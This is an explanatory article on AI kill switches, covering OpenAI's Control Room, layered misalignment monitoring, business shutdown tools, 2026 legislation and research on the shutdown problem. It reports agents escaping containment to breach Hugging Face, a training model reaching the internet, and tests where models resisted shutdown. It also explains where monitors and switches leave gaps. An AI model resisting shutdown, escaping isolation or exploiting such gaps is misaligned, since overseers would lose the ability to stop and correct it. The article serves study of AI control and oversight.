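# Kill switches for AI systems and blockchain networks: designs, failures and the dispute over their risks

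## What is a kill switch, and what does it have to stop?

A kill switch is a way, prepared in advance, to stop a system quickly in an emergency. Factories have long had them. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, describes the factory version as "one big switch, and it shuts off all the machines". He calls the AI version "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

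The factory switch works because every machine in the building draws its power from the same line. Whoever cuts the line doesn't need to know what any machine is doing, and no machine can carry on in another building. AI is different on both counts. The core of an AI model is its weights, a very large set of numbers that a company produces by training. The weights are a file that anyone with access can copy, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power ("compute") can run the model. Running a trained model to produce answers or actions is called inference, and thousands of machines in several countries can run the same weights at once. A company can turn off one server, but as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* puts it, "There's no single plug to pull".

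Whether a company can shut off its AI model depends largely on who holds the weights. The company behind a hosted model keeps them on servers it owns or rents, and it can refuse the requests customers send over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its maker cannot recall the copies.

Most of the recent worry concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions through software, often without step-by-step instructions. An agent is typically an ordinary program that repeatedly sends requests to a model. The program performs the action named in the model's answer and includes the result in its next request. A defender can therefore halt the program or cut its connection to the model, which leaves the program running with nothing to direct it. Neither method undoes what the agent has already done, such as sending a payment or starting a second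 program on somebody else's computer.

### What there is to stop

A kill switch may need to stop something as small as one request or as large as every copy of a model in the world. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. Axios reports that it lets an operator halt a single request, a session (a run of connected requests), one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause one session. The user then reviews what happened and may let the model continue if the alarm was false. Before it had that monitor, OpenAI paused all access to the model, which was then in limited internal use, because the model had failed in ways that the company's tests had not covered.

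"Stopping a model" can mean stopping inference, so that the model no longer runs, or ending users' access to it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that was still in committee in September, lists these as separate abilities. A company that has cut off its customers may still be running the model for its own research.

Cutting power to a data centre stops every model and everything else running there, but copies elsewhere continue. When the target is a training run, the dangerous model may not exist yet. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) separate the capacity to restrict training from the capacities to restrict inference and post-training (further training that adapts a model after the main run). They point out that once someone has trained a dangerous system, measures against training lose relevance and governments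 would need to concentrate on inference. In practice, training and inference overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts its weights according to the results, so stopping the model's output also halts the training.

A kill switch may also have to stop every copy of the weights, wherever it is. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", because "You literally unplug a cable". Doing it across the world would be "an almost impossible thing to do". People who disagree about whether an AI kill switch is easy or impossible may therefore have different targets in mind.

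### The six parts of a kill switch

Any kill switch needs six things to work: a way to detect the problem, a decision to act, the authority to act, a mechanism that stops the system, the ability to reach every copy of it, and a safe way to restart. The mechanism gets most of the attention, but a failure in any of the other five can make it useless.

An attack has to be noticed before anyone will use a kill switch to stop it, and detection is currently a weak point. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses AI to watch its own AI for sabotage. In a test with 40 simulated attacks, the monitors missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only 8 in every trial, according to Axios. The attacks were designed for the test, so the results are weak evidence of how often a monitor would miss everyday misbehaviour.

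Somebody then has to decide to use the switch, perhaps before the facts are known and against their own interest. A shutdown costs a company money and helps its competitors, and Vermeer told Hall that the incentives "are just not aligned" with using a switch even where building one is trivial. OpenAI has tried to address this by making a pause the default. Axios reports that when the company's monitor raises an alarm about an agent, responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The decision can therefore take much longer than the shutdown itself. OpenAI's Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs, takes at most 35 seconds to cut off a model's output, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that this time is counted only from when the instruction to stop arrives.

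Authority determines who can decide to use a kill switch. Inside a company, account settings can control this. According to *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the manual for MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, only an account with the right permissions can quarantine an agent, and a log records who did it. Other designs use threshold approval, which requires a set number of key holders, such as two of three, to agree to an action, so one stolen key or one panicking official is not enough. Governments have settled much less. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, call it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

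The mechanism that carries out the stop may cut a cable, revoke a password or refuse a request. Its designers also have to choose what happens if it breaks. A fail-closed system stops if its control breaks or stops sending a signal, while a fail-open system keeps running. A train's dead man's handle is fail-closed because the brakes come on when the driver lets go. Nitzberg suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could work the same way and run only if a message arrived from the authorities every minute. This kind of recurring permission is called a keep-alive signal.

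An intruder or a misbehaving AI system can defeat a fail-open switch by disabling the control. Disabling a fail-closed switch shuts the system down, so the attacker would have to forge the permission to keep it running. But an ordinary fault, or a saboteur who wants an outage, can also stop everything that depends on a fail-closed system. For a hospital or a power grid, that may be worse than a failure to shut down.

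A kill switch may work in one place and still leave an AI system running elsewhere. Agent Kill Switch blocks an agent only at the gateways (MuleSoft calls them "model proxies") where the customer has applied it, so an agent with another route to a model could keep going. For whole models, Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown relatively straightforward, technically, if the systems have stayed inside data centres, but they are unsure that anyone could shut down a system that has spread across personal computers.

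A kill switch also needs a way to restart what it stopped, because people will hesitate to use one they cannot undo. MuleSoft tells its customers they can reverse a mistaken quarantine "in seconds". Larger stops take longer to reverse. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused inference with its most advanced models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then went through the remaining workloads one at a time.

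### The same problem on blockchains

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions. Many independent computers each keep a copy, and its builders usually intend that no single owner can turn it off. Validators are the computers that help decide which transactions the record accepts; on many networks, the record stops growing if enough of them go offline. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. It runs as written unless its code allows someone to change or pause it, so the author has to include a way to pause it before an emergency happens. A fork is a change to the network's rules or history that takes effect only for those who adopt it. If some refuse, they continue with the old version and the network splits in two. The software for a fork may be quick to write, but authority and reach are harder to secure because nobody can order everyone who holds a copy to adopt it.

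### Four families of design

A kill switch can work through software, hardware, law, or an agreement among people. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a software switch at OpenAI. Every research job there carries an identifying number, and before a model produces output for a job, the inference engine (the system that runs the model) checks with Control Room that the job may continue. Once a monitor stops the job through Control Room, the check fails and the output ends. The design is fail-closed, so if Control Room goes down, the engines refuse every request.

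Software of this kind works only if the chips it runs on work as they should. In a speech reported in TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said of the kill switch, "It has to be built into the hardware." In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a hardware design in which AI chips would run only with a valid operating licence. Withholding the licence would cut off an AI system's computing power.

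A legal kill switch is an order that someone else has to carry out. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at scale, so it had to shut both models down for all users worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

Social switches depend on people agreeing to act together. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a proposal from a campaign group, describes a world leader finding evidence that a system is catastrophically dangerous and alerting other leaders, who all then shut down any system trained with nearly as much computing power. Governments would hold drills to keep the arrangement working, such as a five-minute shutdown of all advanced AI services every six months. Nobody has tried this, and it would also need the other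 families of switch, namely laws that bind the companies and software or chips that can carry out a shutdown.

### Is "switch" the wrong word?

Some researchers think the name is misleading. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that talk of a single kill switch is "reductive" because AI is a web of so many interconnected technologies. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, prefers to speak of "an ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. He says these actions depend on a company deciding beforehand how it will respond.

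Framings and metaphors can affect policy agendas and how well laws work, according to *AI is Like…*, a review of the literature on metaphors for AI. A legislator who pictures a kill switch as a red button may write careful rules about who presses it but none about monitoring, which Baker and Kahana both regard as key.

The objection is sound as a warning about the picture of a factory lever, but it has less force against the actual designs called kill switches. MuleSoft's product can stop a single agent, and OpenAI's monitor can pause a single session. The bill in Congress provides for a graduated response, with measures that range from slowing a system to shutting it down, depending on the severity of the incident. It would not create "a single button in a government building", according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. All three are closer to Kahana's ecosystem than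 to the factory lever.

### How the subject reached legislatures in 2026

News coverage used the phrase "kill switch" well before it appeared in a bill. Sloan (2024), in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'*, used it for the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

Events in 2026 brought the kill switch into law-making. That spring, Anthropic's Mythos model demonstrated how vulnerable the internet was to capable AI. In April, Fox Business asked President Trump whether AI needed safeguards or a kill switch, and he answered "there should be" (Future of Life Institute, *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). The Commerce Department's order followed in June. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat,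 and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu argued that the June order had shown that Washington had nothing between "do nothing" and "a shutdown felt around the world". Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in its development.

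Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, then took up the idea. He told the BBC on 14 September that most AI companies already have ways to shut their systems down, according to *Anthropic's Jack Clark* (Constantin, 2026). The open questions were whether the law should require a kill switch and whether a third party should be able to verify it. Such verification is largely missing; for example, when OpenAI announced Control Room two months later, CIOL noted that the company had disclosed no independent results on its performance. On the day of Clark's interview, Trump called warnings that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX" and described efforts to restrict AI as a "SICK conspiracy", according to *AI firms may need mandatory 'kill switches', says Anthropic co-founder* (Rai).

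## How do companies stop AI running on their own servers?

Outsiders cannot easily check Clark's statement that most AI companies can already shut their systems down, but OpenAI has published how it does so in its own research. *Control Room*, a post of 9 November 2026, describes a switch of the same name. The switch covers every research job that draws output from a model, including training runs, evaluations and data processing.

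Control Room does not cover ChatGPT or the models OpenAI sells to other businesses. According to Raj, the servers behind those products are more centralised, and OpenAI already had ways to take a public model down. Research was harder because it runs on many separate programs that change all the time.

### How Control Room stops a job

Control Room links the researchers' own programs and the inference engines to a central service that records which jobs may continue. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) follows one job through the system:

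1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room under an approved safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead.
2. Control Room records the job and returns an identifier.
3. The job attaches this identifier to each request it sends to an inference engine.
4. Before it answers, the engine passes the identifier to Control Room and asks for permission.
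5. If Control Room grants permission, the engine runs the model and sends the output back to the job.
6. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
7. The job's code is still running and may send another request. Control Room now denies permission, and the engine refuses.

Control Room stops an experiment wherever it is running. According to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA*, one experiment may use several models on many engines, and all of them reject it once Control Room has marked its identifier, while other experiments continue. Responders don't have to find the machines involved or shut down a whole cluster to stop one experiment.

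The engines share a small amount of uniform code, so one check there covers every experiment, including those with bugs. If OpenAI had put the check in the researchers' programs instead, every researcher would have had to include it, and any of them could have broken it by accident. The check also doesn't depend on the model's willingness to be stopped, because the engine rejects the request before the model runs.

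Control Room cuts off only the model's output, so a script that an agent has already started will keep copying files or sending traffic until someone stops it separately.

An engine that never requests permission to run would also bypass the switch. Clubic reports that OpenAI has scripts and AI agents constantly searching its infrastructure for engines running without Control Room, whether through error or malice.

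Under the fail-closed rule, a breakdown of Control Room halts research. OpenAI can tolerate this because its customers don't depend on the research engines. If the same rule applied to ChatGPT, one software fault could cause a worldwide outage. At launch the rule covered every experiment on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to the rest of its research within days.

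### Why stopping takes up to 35 seconds

The delay comes from a cache, which stores recent approvals. After Control Room approves a job, the system reuses that approval for a while instead of sending a new query with every request. A stop order that arrives a moment later takes full effect only when the stored approval expires. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes OpenAI as saying it needs the cache to support the volume of traffic.

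Caching approvals reduces the number of checks but delays stop orders. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 pairings of a job with an engine are active at once and each handles 20 requests a second. Without a cache, Control Room would have to answer 200,000 checks a second. If each approval lasts *T* seconds, each pairing needs only one check every *T* seconds, or 10,000/*T* checks a second in total. A stop order that arrives at a random moment then waits *T*/2 seconds on average and *T* seconds at most.

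| Life of a stored approval | Checks per second | Average wait on one engine | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cache | 200,000 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1 second | 10,000 | 0.5 seconds | 1 second |
| 5 seconds | 2,000 | 2.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 35 seconds | about 286 | 17.5 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 5 minutes | about 33 | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |

Halving the wait doubles the number of checks. In this example, a longer cache than OpenAI's would not be worth the added delay, since going from 35 seconds to five minutes avoids only about 250 checks a second. Cutting the wait from five seconds to one adds 8,000 checks a second, and removing the cache altogether adds another 190,000.

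Caching approvals also speeds up ordinary work. If a check takes ten milliseconds, it delays every request by that long without a cache, but only one request in 700 with a 35-second cache. Stored approvals could let jobs keep running during a brief fault in Control Room that would otherwise stop all research at once.

The average wait understates how long a large job takes to stop completely. If a job uses 100 engines whose approvals expire at different times, the last engine will probably stop close to the 35-second limit. Large jobs, which may be the most urgent to stop, would therefore tend to take the longest.

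OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. Checking every request would do that, but each check would add traffic. Control Room might generate less traffic by sending each stop order straight to the engines and keeping the expiring approvals as a backup in case a message gets lost.

An agent that takes one action every five seconds can take seven more during a 35-second delay, which is enough to delete files or send a payment. But the delay is short compared with the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do.

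### From alert to pause

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the monitoring that leads to a stop order. It has four layers, and the later ones use more computing power on fewer cases. The first layer uses activation probes, small programs that check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns as it works. OpenAI set them to catch as much as possible, accepting false alarms as a result. It is still testing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends on a random 5% of the activity they clear for further checks, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*.

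An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent, which can read the original agent's full history and run code in an isolated environment, reconstructs what happened. For sensitive jobs, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs before anyone gets an alert.

The timing of these checks limits how fast an alert can come. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the reviewer directly checks the most advanced training runs and OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent Codex, without the probes. It does this at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. An agent can do a lot in one long turn, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

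According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity.

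If both half-hours run out and the stop then takes its full 35 seconds, the model's output ends just over an hour after the monitors first detected the activity. The stop accounts for about 1% of that time, so making it instantaneous would save little time as long as people make the decision.

In early September, The Next Web (2026) reported that people still decided on pauses and that OpenAI's goal was fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. By November, according to Clubic, OpenAI was letting a monitoring model stop an experiment without waiting for a human in serious enough cases. That saves up to half an hour but removes the person who would have caught a false alarm. CIOL notes that OpenAI has given no figures for how often it has used Control Room to end a job or how many of those interventions followed false alerts.

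OpenAI estimates that monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the inference being monitored. This gives companies a reason to monitor only the work they consider risky, and in July 2026 OpenAI's choice of what to monitor left a gap.

### The Hugging Face breach

That month OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a research model it used only internally. Agents running on the model escaped the environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Clubic puts their number at nearly 700. According to Diario TI, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials there, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents also hacked four other services,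 which OpenAI did not name.

OpenAI already had monitors for this kind of misbehaviour but had not turned them on for these tests. It had concentrated its monitoring on models in internal use and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest. A faster off switch would not have helped, because no monitor was running to alert anyone to the problem.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its present monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The agents breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours after that point. Staff could have spent the full half-hour ruling out a false alarm and still had more than a day to act, so a shutdown that took 35 minutes instead of 35 seconds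 would still have come before the breach.

The replay is weaker evidence for the quality of the new monitors. OpenAI ran it itself, and Diario TI found no published outside validation. The company had also expanded its monitoring in response to this incident, so the new system ought to catch it. A replay of one attack also can't show how many false alarms the same settings would raise in an ordinary week. Outsiders have had little to check the company's account against. When Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, pressed OpenAI over the incidents, the company did not send the logs, and Casar called the refusal deeply concerning.

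Anthropic's monitors have gaps too. They missed half the simulated attacks in the company's own test, and Axios reports that the research nonprofit METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in three weeks of attacking the company's system.

If training penalises a model whenever a monitor flags its behaviour, the model may learn to hide that behaviour instead of stopping it, which makes the monitor less effective. OpenAI treats this as a separate problem in its account of its monitors, which also describes the tests, audits and simulated attacks the company uses to find what the monitors miss.

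The monitoring gap that the July agents got through is now much smaller. Diario TI reports that OpenAI monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning training run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, as well as most work with somewhat less capable models.

In September this wider monitoring caught a real escape, but the response was slow. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated and, according to Clubic, asked an outside chatbot questions. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The agent still ran for two and a half hours, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, and most of that time came after the alert.

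OpenAI had published its 30-minute rule in August. If the rule applied to this alert, the run should have stopped well before it did, unless the responders had wrongly concluded that the alarm was false. Control Room, which OpenAI announced about six weeks after Stan's report, can shorten only the delay that comes after the decision to stop. Detection was missing in July, while in September it worked but the response was slow. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment.

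### Tools sold to businesses

Most businesses that use AI agents buy the model's output from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Because they don't run the model themselves, they can't build a check into the inference engine and have to interrupt the agent somewhere else. The Indian Express names Nvidia, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike among the firms that have developed kill switches or other controls since the break-ins. Such tools differ mainly in what they cut off.

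MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch cuts off an agent's access to its model, much as Control Room does, but only at gateways the customer controls. OpenAI can refuse a job at every engine it owns.

CrowdStrike's approach is to stop the agent on the computer where it runs. The company's main business is software that customers install on their machines to monitor the programs there. With this software, a defender can end the agent's program, block it from restarting and disconnect the machine from the network. Blocking restarts matters because administrators often set server programs to restart automatically after a crash, so a killed agent may be running again within seconds. Disconnecting the machine prevents the agent from reaching any outside model, but it also interrupts whatever else the machine was doing. None of this helps with an agent that runs on a supplier's servers, where the customer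 can't install anything.

A business can also revoke the agent's credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and digital tokens that let it into other systems. The agent may still be running and getting answers from its model, but the payment system or the customer database no longer accepts its requests. This works even if nobody knows which machine the agent is on. It can be slow, because many services save traffic by accepting a signed token until it expires, without checking whether anyone has revoked it. Control Room's cache involves the same trade-off. Tokens often last for minutes or hours. An agent with permission to create new accounts may also hold credentials that nobody has a record of.

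In a serious incident, a business would probably want to revoke the agent's credentials, block its access to the model and stop its program, because any one of these steps alone leaves something working. Everyday problems require much less. On some platforms, any user can cancel a running agent from the screen where it is working, and an administrator needs to step in only if the agent hangs.

### Copies and systems out of reach

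All these switches depend on controlling something the AI system needs, whether that is an engine, a gateway, a computer or an account. Control Room's check is in OpenAI's engines, not the model's weights, so a thief who copied the weights could run them with ordinary inference software that never contacts Control Room. Stopping that copy would require a control in the chips or somebody with power over the thief's computers.

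Protecting the weights therefore matters as much to a company's own kill switch as stopping the model quickly. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) outlined how the company protects unreleased models on its research supercomputers. Two years later, OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. Someone trying to steal the weights would want that kind of access, although having it is not the same as taking them.

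OpenAI has also released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. It cannot recall the weights once they are public, so it had to look for dangers before release. Anything it found later could only inform the next release. Its researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity to see how much harm a malicious user could do with it.

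A company also cannot stop a model that a competitor runs, which could matter even for an agent that started on the company's own servers. The agent that escaped in September was already sending questions to an outside chatbot. When Control Room stops a job, it leaves the job's program running, so a program with internet access could in principle keep getting answers from another company's model after OpenAI's engines had rejected its requests. To prevent that, OpenAI would have to block the program's network access or end the program.

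## Would an AI system allow itself to be switched off?

Control Room works whether or not a model complies, but not every switch does. An operator may have to tell an agent to stop, and an agent with wide access to a company's computers might interfere with a switch before anyone uses it. Researchers argued about whether an AI system would interfere in this way long before they had systems capable enough to test.

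### Why a system with a goal might avoid shutdown

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-preservation would be a subgoal of most objectives. A machine needs no fear of death for this to be true. If someone switches off a robot on its way to fetch coffee, the coffee never arrives, so avoiding the switch helps with the errand. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the point general in 2012. Some intermediate aims, he wrote, are "convergent", meaning that they help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out how the argument gets from there to shutdown:

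1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it preserves itself.
2. Agents with those goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation.
3. Avoiding shutdown is a form of self-preservation, so these agents are likely to avoid shutdown.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The inference to step 2 is more doubtful, because it works best for an agent with a single goal. Thorstad points out that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want. Staying on against their wishes would then serve one goal and damage another, and nobody can say what the agent would do without knowing its goals and how much weight it gives each. He adds that arguments about human extinction need the stronger conclusion that an agent would resist being switched off even when staying on would lead to catastrophe. A catastrophe would ruin many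 of the goals an agent might have.

A trained model may not pursue goals in this way. Nobody writes an objective into a language model, and training may produce something closer to a set of habits, such as finishing tasks and following instructions, than a single aim that governs every plan. The habit of following instructions can include following an instruction to stop.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives a mathematical reason to expect trained agents to avoid shutdown. Many different sets of values would produce the same good behaviour in training but differ elsewhere. In a new situation, an agent might have a choice between shutting down and carrying on. For any set of values that makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the value of being off with the value of a state the agent can return to repeatedly makes carrying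 on the best choice, provided the agent gives enough weight to the future. With nine such states, shutting down is best in at most one in ten of the possible arrangements of values.

That calculation assumes training is equally likely to produce any of the arrangements. Thorstad finds this implausible because models generalise from their training, so one that has learned not to steal is unlikely to steal an object just because it is unfamiliar. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values is little guide to what it will do with the values it has.

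### The off-switch game

The coffee robot avoids the switch because it takes its goal for granted. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot that tries to do what a person wants without being sure what that is. The robot has a plan, and U is the plan's value to the person. The person knows U, while the robot has only a set of probabilities for it. The robot moves first and has three options:

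- It can act at once and bypass the switch. This is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's probabilities.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the plan and waiting. A rational person allows the plan if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)].

max(U, 0) is never less than either U or 0, so deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, because the person's choice then gives the robot information it lacks.

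Suppose the robot gives its plan a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad.

But people make mistakes. Suppose the person chooses wrongly with probability *e*. The good plan then goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and the bad plan with probability *e*, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*. That falls to zero at *e* = 3/7, or about 43%. If the person is wrong more often than that, the robot does better by switching itself off.

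A robot that switches itself off is useless but not dangerous. The danger comes when the robot is confident enough in its plan that acting has a positive expected value, because its best alternative to deferring is then to bypass the switch. The table keeps the same payoffs and changes only the robot's confidence.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Error rate at which deferring stops paying | What the robot does beyond that rate |
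|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% | Bypasses the switch |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% | Bypasses the switch |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | Any error at all | Bypasses the switch |

In the bottom row, the robot is certain that U is +10. It gets 10 by acting and 10 − 10*e* by deferring, so deferring leaves it worse off unless the person never errs. The 99% row is more worrying, since few operators could promise to be wrong less than once in 50 decisions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that learns about the person from signals. If the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

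Deferring helps only because the person's choice depends on U. If lightning tripped the switch with probability *q* regardless of the plan, deferring would be worth (1 − *q*) × E[U]. That lies between E[U] and 0, so it is never more than the larger of the two.

Sometimes a robot should ignore the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. They also show that making a robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem, because a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants accepts oversight more readily but makes worse choices. The loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

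The game has two larger weaknesses. It assumes that the robot is already trying to maximise the person's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee through training. It also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself.

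### Designing an agent that accepts shutdown

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues called for a "corrigible" agent, which does more than wait for permission. It tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it develops. The shutdown problem is the task of building a useful agent that meets at least the shutdown requirement.

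Soares and colleagues examined utility indifference, which compensates an agent for being shut down. If carrying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 0, the designers add 10 to the value of shutting down. The agent then gains nothing by blocking the switch or by protecting it, so it has no reason to repair a switch that breaks. Even a small benefit from blocking the switch, such as saving a little time on its task, would give the agent a reason to block it.

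Too much compensation causes the opposite problem. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) discusses an agent whose rewards are negative everywhere except in the off state, where they are zero. The agent shuts itself down at the first opportunity, which is fairly safe but leaves the work undone.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how interruptions affect what an agent learns. If staff stop a warehouse robot whenever it goes near the stairs, for example, it might learn to avoid the stairs, which is fine, but it might instead learn to avoid the staff. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change forced on the robot's behaviour. They proved that, within limits on how often interruptions happen, certain learning methods reach the same policy they would have reached without any. These methods, called off-policy, can learn the value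 of one course of action while the agent follows another. The result covers the side effects of interruptions on learning, but it doesn't show that an agent that already understands its switch, and can plan around it, would leave it alone.

An agent that obeys a shutdown command may still fail to stop everything it has started. The formal definition in *Human Control* (2023) separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which is complete only if any subagents have stopped too.

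The philosopher Elliott Thornley has shown how hard it is to design an agent that neither resists shutdown nor seeks it. In his model, the agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. Suppose it values staying on at 10 and being off at 4, and there is a 50% chance of a press if it does nothing. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 7. Cutting the chance of a press to 10% increases that to 9.4, while raising the chance to 90% reduces it to 4.6, so the agent interferes to keep itself running. If it preferred being off, it would try to get the button pressed. Thornley's theorem extends this to any agent that satisfies six conditions. Most are standard requirements of consistent choice, such as transitivity (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C).

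Thorstad objects to the condition that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows. He says this leaves out the request to shut down. A dog may want to eat what it has found on the pavement but still drop it when its owner says so. A request to shut down is also evidence that something has gone wrong, and an agent that cared about people would take it into account. The off-switch game relies on the same reasoning, so this argument has the same weakness. An agent that is sure of itself, or that doesn't care what people want, learns nothing useful from the request. Thorstad replies that an agent can be imperfectly aligned without being so indifferent to people that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

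Thornley's own solution drops a different standard condition, that an agent can rank any two outcomes. His agent has preferences between futures of the same length but none between a shorter future and a longer one, so it has no reason to sacrifice anything for extra time. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to behave this way in small grid games where they collected coins. The agents learned to choose between short and long games roughly at random and to play well in both.

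An agent that picks at random how long to run may pass up time it could have used well. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100, an ordinary agent collects 100 by choosing the long game, while one that picks at random averages 50.5. Thorstad shows that this loss grows without limit as coins are added to the long game. He doubts that the loss is worth accepting until there is better evidence that AI systems resist shutdown when it matters.

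### Self-preservation or confused instructions?

Much of that evidence comes from one kind of test. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a US group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned each one partway through that asking for the next problem would shut it down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the models were instructed to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3. Grok 4's rate fell only to 72%, but it dropped to 2% when the instruction explicitly took priority over everything else.

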